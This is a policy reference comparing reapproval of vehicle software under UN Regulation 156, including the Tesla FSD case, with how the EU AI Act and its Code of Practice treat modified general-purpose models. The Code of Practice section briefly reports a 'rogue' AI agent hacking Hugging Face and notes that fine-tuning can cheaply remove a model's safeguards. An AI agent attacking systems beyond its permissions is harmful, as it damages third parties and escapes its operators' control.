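UN regulations have a similar scheme. They usually say that a revision is enough if the change is unlikely to have "appreciable adverse effects" and the vehicle still meets the requirements. This is more lenient toward improvements than the FDA's rule for 510(k) devices, under which a significant benefit can also require a new clearance. But an improvement that makes the old test results out of date still leads to an extension.

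An extension is usually much less work than a new approval, because the evidence on unaffected parts remains valid. The authority chooses between the two, whereas a hiring tool vendor or an American device maker assesses its own changes. However, the authority only sees what the carmaker reports, and a carmaker that fails to notice that a patch has altered the brakes will not report it. The system therefore depends on carmakers checking their own updates properly, and Regulation 156 is mostly about making them do so.

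### The audited update system

Under the regulation, the authority assesses the company's procedures for updating software and, separately, the vehicle type. The procedures make up a "software update management system", which covers how the company identifies software versions, decides which cars should get an update, tests it, protects it from tampering and keeps records. The company signs a declaration that these processes "are installed and will be maintained". If the authority is satisfied after an audit, it issues a certificate of compliance, which the company needs to get a vehicle type approved under the regulation.

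The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier, according to Intecs Solutions' *R156* (2021), an overview by an Italian engineering company. A company that lets its procedures deteriorate can therefore lose the certificate even if none of its updates has caused an accident. American device makers have no such certificate. The FDA can inspect their quality systems and read their letters to file, but iRhythm's case shows how long a poor judgement can stay in a company's records before anyone outside the company reviews it.

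An audit of procedures cannot show that each decision was right. A carmaker may have an excellent form for assessing updates and fill it in carelessly, and an auditor who samples a few updates every three years may miss this.

Countries also disagree about who should do the auditing. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the company's update system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. According to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle rule-making, Germany proposed in March 2026 that the same authority must do both. The United Kingdom objected that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would greatly affect companies that use several authorities. By May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal on the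 requirements for approval authorities.

### A number for each approved function

A modern car has many approved functions, such as steering, braking and lane keeping, each under its own UN regulation. Regulation 156 links the software behind each function to its approval through an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the regulation that covers the function. The identifier for steering software, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79, is RX79SWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* defines the RXSWIN as an identifier, chosen by the manufacturer, for the software relevant to approval under a given regulation.

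The maker has to change the RXSWIN only when a software modification leads to an extension or a new approval. For each RXSWIN, the maker keeps a register of the software versions it covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run slightly different code, as long as the differences did not require the authority to amend the approval.

An inspector must be able to read the number through a standard interface, at least the car's diagnostic port. Where the car does not store the number, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to declare the software versions and the approvals they relate to, and to update that declaration whenever the versions change. In principle, an inspector can then check whether a particular car has the software that the authority approved. Neither the AI Act nor American device law offers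 such a simple check. For example, a recruiter who uses a hiring tool has no standard way to find out whether the version in use is the one that the vendor assessed.

WP.29 tightened these rules in November 2025 by adopting the "01 series of amendments" to Regulation 156 (a new series is roughly a new edition). Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted for it and none against. According to the European Commission (2025), such amendments enter into force unless enough parties object within six months, which made mid-2026 the earliest date. Under the interpretation in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the new series requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses when it updates registered cars, except for systems the maker doesn't plan to update. The same paper proposes dropping the duty to declare each change of version, since the RXSWIN would make it redundant.

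The new series may also require changes to the company's procedures, so the declaration and the certificate must now state which series they apply to. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records that several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of these certificates. An authority could therefore refuse to rely on another country's audit of the same company, although industry representatives thought mutual recognition might sometimes be necessary.

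Who should have access to the maker's register remains unsettled. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asks whether access should extend beyond the authority that granted the approval, because the rules appear to limit it to that authority. If other authorities have no access, a French inspector could read the number on a car approved in the Netherlands but could not look up which software versions the number stands for.

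### What the maker must check

Before each update, the maker must assess and record whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved. The regulation counts changing configuration settings as a software update, so even adjusting a threshold requires this assessment. The maker must also consider whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at the time of approval. This covers features that are built into a car but switched off until the owner pays to unlock them.

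UNECE's text lists three things to consider:

1. whether the maker will have to modify entries in the information package, which is the file behind the approval
2. whether the existing test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification"
3. whether any change to the car's functions will affect its type approval.

Unlike the questions in the AI Act and the FDA's flowchart, the point about test results concerns the evidence rather than the product. A carmaker may be confident that its new braking software stops the car sooner, but if the tests measured the old software, they no longer support the approval. Checking the test results also deals with cumulative drift better than comparing each version with the previous one, because the tests were done on the approved vehicle and the maker has to ask every time whether they still apply to the current one.

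For every update, the maker also has to record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those are type approved, and whether the maker sought approval. The maker must confirm that the update passed its tests and will be installed safely. An auditor can therefore see which updates the maker decided not to report, and why.

These duties can be interpreted in different ways, so WP.29 also has a non-binding interpretation document. An April 2026 proposal to revise it to match the 01 series went to WP.29's June 2026 session. The proposed text explains how a maker can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits, with reference to the industry standard ISO 24089. It also covers updates to registered cars, including how to assess their effect on compliance.

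### Cars already on the road

Type approval began as a check on cars leaving the factory. Once an owner registers a car, national registration law applies, and it varies by country. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, wrote that to change approved software in registered cars, a maker needs an extension or new approval under type approval law, as well as national laws that permit such a change after registration. He called for countries to harmonise those laws.

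Suppose a maker stops building a model in 2026 and wants to improve its emergency braking in 2029. By then the UN may have adopted stricter braking rules for new cars, and the old cars' sensors may not be good enough to meet them. If the update had to meet the new rules, the maker would probably not release it, and owners would miss a feasible improvement. The maker may also have told the authority that production has ended, so there may be no approval still in force to extend.

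GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would amend thirteen regulations, including those on steering, lane keeping and driver assistance. Makers could apply for new approvals that distinguish the software for registered cars from the software for new ones, without repeating tests unnecessarily. An earlier version of the proposal also clarifies that the rules on ending production do not apply when a maker wants an extension in order to update registered vehicles. The proposal would require makers to give the test laboratory information on the hardware and software that influence performance.

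Regulation 156 also requires the maker to tell the owner, before installing an update, its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. If driving during installation would be unsafe, the car must prevent it. Afterwards the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what it changed. These rules go further than anything in the AI Act, but they require notices for every update, whereas Ferrario and Hatherley would limit notices to changes that affect how far users should rely on a system.

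### New steering software, step by step

Suppose a carmaker's lane-keeping function steers gently through bends. The function comes under the steering regulation, which allows a passenger car a sideways acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared (m/s²). The carmaker has declared a maximum of 2.0 m/s² for the function. Drivers complain that it stops working in tighter bends, so the engineers write new software that raises the limit to 2.5 m/s².

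The sideways acceleration of a car in a bend is its speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. At 100 km/h, which is 27.8 metres per second, the old limit lets the car follow a bend with a radius of about 386 metres, and the new one a bend of about 309 metres. The release then goes through these steps:

1. The maker identifies the cars that would get the update and confirms that the software is compatible with their hardware.
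2. It looks for connected systems. Stability control and the car's driver assistance may both rely on the steering, so the update may affect their approvals too.
3. It checks the update against the steering approval. The declared limit is an entry in the information package, and that entry has to change. The regulation tests the function at 80% to 90% of the declared limit, so the old test never went above 1.8 m/s². The new test has to reach at least 2.0, and the old results therefore no longer cover the car.
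4. It applies to the authority that granted the approval. A technical service, meaning a test laboratory that the authority has designated, tests the new software, and the authority extends the approval.
5. It gives the software a new RX79SWIN and enters the new versions in the register.
6. It confirms that national law allows the change in registered cars, informs the owners, and sends out the update in a form that the car can verify as genuine. If the installation fails, the car must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state.

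If the engineers had only corrected an error that filled up the steering computer's diagnostic log, the maker would still have to do the same checks. But the update would not affect the limit, the steering behaviour or the test results, so the maker would record its reasons, keep the old RX79SWIN and release the update without an application.

This case is easy to decide under the steering regulation because the relevant property is one declared number that a laboratory can measure on a test track, whereas software that has learned to drive from examples has no such number.

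### Driving software trained on data

Three sets of rules now cover the more advanced systems in Europe:

| Rules | What they cover | Changes that the maker must report |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024 | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises | Changes to the approved type, including the system's characteristics and design |
| UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 | Automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, during which the driver may stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over | Changes to the approved type, including the system's characteristics and design |
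| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and automated valet parking | Changes to the particulars recorded in the EU approval |

In each case the authority then decides between a revision, an extension and a new approval. The EU regulation, originally written for small production series, also relies on Regulation 156 for software updates.

UNECE's members have also been drafting general rules for automated driving systems, which were on course for a vote in June 2026. Because of the six-month objection period, the rules could not take effect before about the end of the year. The draft requires the maker to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. If an update, even a small one, undermined part of that argument, the maker would presumably have to revise it.

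None of these rules sets a threshold for retraining, such as how far a new neural network's behaviour may differ from the old one's. The maker has to apply the general questions in Regulation 156, and the one about test results is hard to answer for a retrained network. Engineers can identify which tests a new steering limit affects, but retraining a network that controls the whole car may make it better at roundabouts and worse when a cyclist appears from behind a parked van. Nobody can detect such changes by reading the code.

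A strict authority could conclude that every retraining makes the old test results obsolete and requires an extension of the approval, so the maker might have to apply every few weeks. A lenient one could let the maker rerun its own tests and treat the approval as unaffected if the car still passes. The approval would then be only as reliable as the maker's test set, and developers can end up fitting the system to that set if they use it for every version.

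### Tesla in the Netherlands

The best current example is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on most kinds of road while the driver watches. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, became the first in Europe to approve it. The approval is based partly on Regulation 171 and partly on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation. According to Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, Tesla had to document compliance with more than 400 requirements.

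Article 39 covers technology that does not fit the current rules. The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. An authority can then grant a provisional approval valid only in its own country. Other EU countries may recognise it, and it becomes valid across the EU if member states vote for it in committee.

The RDW spent more than 18 months assessing FSD Supervised. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by the RDW on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. The RDW compared these data with data from recent Tesla models without FSD and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed them. It concluded that the system was at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. Like the FDA's substantial equivalence test, this comparison measures safety against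 an accepted product rather than a fixed level.

Once the cars were on the road, the RDW required monthly reports instead of the usual yearly ones. It reported that by June 2026 nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system installed had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The RDW does not define a relevant incident there, and the figure is the cars' total distance, which may include driving with the system switched off.

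Even taken at face value, the record is too short to show much about fatal crashes. If incidents happen at random, zero incidents over a distance rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than three per that distance. Here that means one incident per 8 million kilometres. The 1.8 million kilometres of data from before approval could at best have ruled out rates above one per 600,000 kilometres. Deaths on Dutch roads happen roughly once per 200 million kilometres. Monitoring after release can still detect far rarer problems than testing before it, because the 40,000 cars covered 1.8 million kilometres about every five days. But it detects problems only after they happen, and some of the accumulated evidence stops applying each time Tesla replaces the network.

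#### A change that needed no new documents

The approved system let drivers set a "speed offset" of up to 50% above the limit. In a 50 km/h zone, a car could travel at 75 km/h, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. According to Just Auto (2026), Finland's authority listed the offset among its concerns, adding that the car could not exceed 120 km/h on motorways. It was also concerned about overtaking on winding two-way roads and about slippery surfaces at higher speeds.

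In November the RDW approved a set of changes that Tesla had requested. The cap on the speed offset fell from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The RDW said the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. The RDW found that the changes would not worsen the way the system works or drives and would have no unexpected effects. Since the approval still applied under the same conditions, the RDW left the approval documents unchanged and informed the nine other countries that had recognised its approval.

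This makes sense under the rules. Speeds of up to 10% over the limit are within the range the RDW had already accepted, so the old evidence still covers the car. That evidence would not have covered an increase from 10% to 50%. The RDW still assessed the change before Tesla released it, even though the change reduced the risk.

The change had little to do with the test for reapproval. Germany had said that it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the name and limited the offset to 10%. Sweden and France had raised similar objections, as had the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation. The RDW had accepted the 50% offset in April, so the full assessment, with its 400 requirements, did not prevent approval of a feature designed to help drivers break the speed limit. Restricting it took about seven months and pressure from other governments.

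#### Later versions

The approved software was version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). The day before the approval, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a version 15 with ten times as many parameters. If Tesla brings a network of that size to Europe, the old test results would probably no longer cover the car. Tesla would probably need at least an extension of the existing approval, and an authority could reasonably ask for a new approval.

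If the member states vote to accept a system under an Article 39 exemption based on one version's results, the rules do not make clear how far the RDW may extend the approval on its own, for example to a larger network, before they have to vote again. A wide power to extend would let one national authority decide what software runs in cars across the EU, while a narrow power could leave each major version waiting months for a committee.

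Outsiders cannot easily follow how the RDW handles later versions, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it and it does not publish its full assessments. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* asked which edition of Regulation 171 the RDW had applied, how it had verified that the system would be equally safe on other countries' roads, and how it monitors the system in use. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The emails do not show that the RDW gave way, but a manufacturer that resists the cost of a first approval will probably also resist a full assessment of every update.

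EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November despite its earlier concerns, bringing the number of EU countries that allow the system to eleven. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the vote could take place on 15 December.

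### Why the AI Act's test does not apply directly

The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" does not decide when Tesla's software needs reapproval, even though the software is an AI system whose failures can kill. Vehicles fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, so the high-risk duties do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Act amended the vehicle regulation. When the Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy.

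The definition of substantial modification and the duty to reassess are in other parts of the Act, so the Commission does not have to copy them into the type-approval rules. A carmaker that retrains its software therefore faces one test for changes, while the maker of an AI medical device will face two. Lawmakers seem to have wanted to leave undisturbed a system that already had its own authorities and test procedures. That is reasonable for cars, which an outside body checks before sale.

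Type approval has no equivalent of the Act's exemption for changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. A carmaker can get a range of settings approved, as Tesla did with its speed offset, but it cannot get next year's retraining approved today by agreeing on the tests that the retrained system must pass. If an update affects the approval, the carmaker has to go back to the authority, even if both expected the update from the start.

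### The American alternative: release first, recall later

In the United States, no regulator approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards. A manufacturer can likewise send customers new driving software without approval as long as the car still meets the standards, few of which cover how driver assistance should behave. The RDW warns that American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, partly for this reason.

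The main safeguard is the recall. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge, which can be done through a software download.

Tesla's "rolling stop" recall is a good comparison with the speed offset. In October 2020 Tesla began giving some customers software that could drive through an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h), although American traffic law requires a full stop. The car did so only if the driver had chosen a suitable setting, the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meeting NHTSA officials in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars. It removed the function with an over-the-air update and said it knew of no crashes or injuries the function had caused.

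The function was in use for about 15 months, roughly twice as long as the 50% offset lasted in the Netherlands. In both countries, a feature for breaking traffic rules reached the public and the authorities restricted it only afterwards, so the shorter Dutch period does not show that prior approval works twice as well. The RDW had examined and accepted the Dutch feature, while NHTSA never had the chance to refuse the American one.

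Recalls are better suited to urgent repairs. An American carmaker that discovers a dangerous fault can send out a fix the same day. European authorities can order recalls too, but a fix that affects an approved function has to go through the authority first. In the American system, nobody outside the company checks beforehand whether the fix works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autosteer function did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and added more warnings and controls through an update. Four months later, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair had been adequate.

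## General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

No authority approves a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chat assistant, before its provider releases it in the EU. The AI Act requires no conformity assessment or CE mark for these models, and notified bodies have no role. Instead, providers have duties that begin before release and last as long as the model is on the market. A changed model therefore never needs reapproval in the strict sense. The duties that apply after a change depend on whether the result counts as a new model and whether the company that changed it becomes a provider.

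The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many kinds of system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

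The Act itself sets a higher line at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The duties depend on which side of this line a model falls:

- Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
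- Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The guidelines, dated 18 July 2025, do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

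### One model from pre-training onwards

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers make new versions in many connected ways, such as merging the parameters of several versions, and it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

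The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final text with the Commission's preliminary approach of April 2025. It notes that the final text explicitly limits the compute threshold for creating a new model to companies other than the original provider. The original provider could use as much compute on later training as on pre-training and still have the same model, but a new large pre-training run would create a new one. Customers usually cannot tell whether two versions are the same model, because a developer can give versions from the same run different names, or use one name for models from different runs.

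Under the lifecycle rule, the provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk continuously. It must also keep counting the compute used for training. If a company pre-trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 3×10²⁴ on later training, the total is 1.1×10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Whether training after release counts is open to some argument, because recital 111 of the Act refers to compute used "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells providers to track the total throughout the lifecycle.

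The rule also extends a grace period to later versions of older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A version released in June 2027 could therefore still fall within the grace period if it came from the same pre-training run as a model first sold in July 2025. This exemption ends on a fixed date, unlike the one for older high-risk systems in private use.

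The legal basis for the lifecycle rule is not very firm. Recital 97 of the Act states that general-purpose models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models", and it does not limit this to changes by outsiders. A court could therefore conclude that a provider's own retraining sometimes creates a new model too.

One Commission decision works a little like an approval. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The argument can't rest on the model's safeguards, since the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must manage. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify the Commission again when there is a "substantial change" from the facts it presented, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

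### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier, a party that changes a model supplied by someone else, becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

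For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² FLOP uses about 0.03% of the original compute, or a thousandth of the threshold. If one chip performs 5×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 64 chips could do this fine-tuning in under four days, whereas reaching the threshold would take 10,000 chips a little over three weeks. Few companies other than the developers of large models could do that, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

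Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because its provider has not told them. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows this figure | Line if it does not |
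|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁴, no systemic risk | 10²⁴ | 3.3×10²² |
| 3×10²⁵, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁷, systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁴ |

The 10²² FLOP fine-tune is below every threshold in the table. Larger projects can get odd results, since a company that spends 5×10²⁴ FLOP modifying the model in the second row counts as a provider only if it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. It therefore has good reason to estimate that figure, and the Commission accepts estimates that the estimator judges accurate to within 30%. An error of up to 30% could put this model's threshold anywhere between 7×10²⁴ and 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP.

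A company also has to work out whether it counts as the modifier. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface while keeping the parameters on their own servers. The Commission decides case by case who made the change, and an important factor may be who controls the parameters. If the original provider does, the fine-tuned version might be part of the lifecycle of the provider's own model.

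A modifier that becomes a provider has far fewer duties if the original model has no systemic risk. It must add a description of its changes to the model's documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the new data. A modifier outside the EU also needs a representative inside it. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

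CERRE also raises the case of a company that heavily modifies a model but uses it only internally. Recital 97 suggests that such a company has no duties as a provider, as long as the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and the model poses no systemic risk. CERRE considers these conditions hard to apply, because an internal model can gradually become essential to a service that customers use.

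A modifier below the line can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, however little compute it used.

### Do successive modifications add up?

The guidelines compare the compute used for "the modification" with that of the original model, but contain no explicit rule for models that are modified several times.

Suppose that every quarter a company fine-tunes the model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, using 3×10²⁴ FLOP each time and building on its previous version. Each round is well below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the total reaches 9×10²⁴ after three rounds and 1.2×10²⁵ after four. The company becomes a provider in the fourth quarter if the rounds count together, and never if they count separately.

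The case for adding up the compute from separate rounds of training is stronger than the case for counting each round alone. The Commission's test is whether the model has changed significantly, and four rounds change a model as much as one large round would. The guidelines also define training compute as a total, and under them providers of models with systemic risk should, as a general rule, include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If each round counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by splitting its training into parts.

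A company's rounds of fine-tuning should be counted together only when they build on each other. If it makes one version for nurses and another for accountants, each directly from the original model, neither version contains the other's training, so the two should be counted separately.

It is harder to decide whether to add up the compute when different companies make the changes. Suppose four companies each add 3×10²⁴ FLOP and pass the model on. If their compute is added together, the fourth company becomes a provider because of work that it didn't do and may not know about. If it isn't, the model ends up well past the threshold without any company becoming the provider of the changed version. The guidelines emphasize what a modifier can be expected to know, which suggests that the Commission would not hold the fourth company responsible for the whole chain.

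A small modification can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company takes a model trained with 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP and adds 6×10²³, the total just exceeds the threshold, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters. Yet the company has added only about 6% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The Act would presume that the modified model has systemic risk, but nobody would clearly have the duty to notify the Commission.

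### When a provider must update its model report

A provider's own updates never create a new model, so its obligations for those updates depend mostly on the continuing duty to assess systemic risk. The Act describes this duty in little detail, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Providers can sign the code to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't must demonstrate it another way, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

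Before releasing a model, a signatory to the code writes a model report for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include test results, safeguards and the system prompt. It must also name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the explanation.

The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Samwald and colleagues list five examples:

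1. One of the conditions that the provider named in the report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it is able to do in its surroundings have changed materially. This can happen through further training, new tools or more inference compute, which is the calculation a model performs while it answers.
3. People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
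4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

This test is broader than the one-third rule because it depends on the effects of a change. A provider that lets its model search the web and run code may have to update the report, even though this involves no training. The same is true if the provider lets the model spend ten times as long on a problem before answering.

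Weakening safeguards clearly counts, although it is not among the five examples. If the provider's explanation relies on a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons, loosening the filter undermines the explanation. Samwald and colleagues also treat safeguards that have become materially less effective as a reason to review the provider's whole risk management framework.

Under the example about incidents, one company's accident can oblige another to act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Any signatory with a similar model would have to consider whether the incident undermined its own report.

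If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must complete both the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. If something else calls for the update, such as an incident, the provider has a "reasonable" time after learning of the problem.

The duty to reassess before release is the closest these rules come to reapproval, but the provider does the reassessment itself and does not need the AI Office's agreement. The provider sends the office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, which may be after release. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 business days and send a shorter interim report first.

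Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days (four weeks) to evaluate most systemic risks in a full assessment, and they generally require independent external evaluators. A provider that releases a new version every three weeks could not finish one such evaluation before the next release. It does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so the amount of new work depends largely on how convincingly it can show that the old results cover the new version. A similar question about test results arises under UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software, but for general-purpose models no authority checks the answer beforehand.

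Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, inference compute or the number of people with access. If a lighter test shows something worrying, the signatory has to look more closely or do a full assessment.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has triggered one. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and surroundings have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The regular report helps against cumulative drift, because the provider must repeat the risk assessment even if it judged every update in the meantime to be minor. However, the code doesn't require a comparison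 with the first release, so the baseline can move with each report.

A report must also describe how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. Unlike a change plan, this description doesn't exempt later changes from reassessment. A provider that announces a change in March must still reassess the model before releasing the change in June if its effect is material.

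It is not always clear when a provider has released a change, because developers often test new versions on public comparison sites or with selected business customers first. CERRE notes that the Act has a procedure for real-world testing of high-risk systems but apparently none for general-purpose models. A provider that sends 1% of its users to an updated model has probably made the change available and, if so, should have finished any update to the report first.

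### Models judged similarly safe

The code allows lighter treatment for models that are no riskier than one the provider has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Claude models as an example. If the company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

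The assessed model is called the safe reference model. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for treating another model as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk:

1. The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
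3. The provider knows of no other difference, for instance in tools, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk that the provider has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly update.

As with the FDA's 510(k) route, each model could be slightly riskier than the last, and the code limits this much as the American rule on change plans does. A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, so a model that relied on the shortcut presumably can't serve as the reference for another. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

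The code of practice has a significant gap. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can be a reference model without a full assessment under it, as long as the provider knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The gap probably matters less each month, because most new models score higher than those of mid-2025.

The shortcut is little help to a provider whose updates make its best model more capable. It suits smaller models and updates that leave capabilities roughly unchanged, such as a change in tone. For those updates the third condition matters most, since capability benchmarks may not detect a change in how a model treats its users. The condition covers only *known* differences, and a provider that tests less will find fewer of them.

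### Effort and effect

Training compute measures the amount of computation used to make a change, while the rule is meant to identify changes with significant effects. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities but defends it as the most suitable measure for now.

Its main argument is that the many companies that fine-tune models must each be able to find out whether they are providers. A company can work out its compute from the number of chips it used, their speed and the hours they ran. If the test depended directly on effects, a small firm that fine-tuned a model to write product descriptions might have to check whether the model had also become better at planning cyberattacks.

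The Commission sets the threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that modifiers are treated equally. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. The one-third threshold is therefore, in effect, a limit on data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion words, a modifier that retrains all its parameters crosses the threshold at about 5 trillion words, whatever the model's size. The Commission argues that a modification this large is relevant to the copyright duties and that the original provider could not have foreseen its effect on systemic risk.

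One objection is that a modifier who knows what it wants to teach a model needs far less data than that. In experiments covered in the next part of this reference, small amounts of fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour a great deal. Removing a model's safeguards could alter its systemic risk, and may take negligible compute compared with the original training.

Whether such a modifier is a provider depends on how strictly the threshold is read. The guidelines present it as an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could in principle find a significant change below the threshold. A law firm's commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), also describes the degree of change as a case-by-case matter. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in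 exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute. A company that relied on this answer would have a fair complaint if the Commission later treated a small fine-tune as a significant change.

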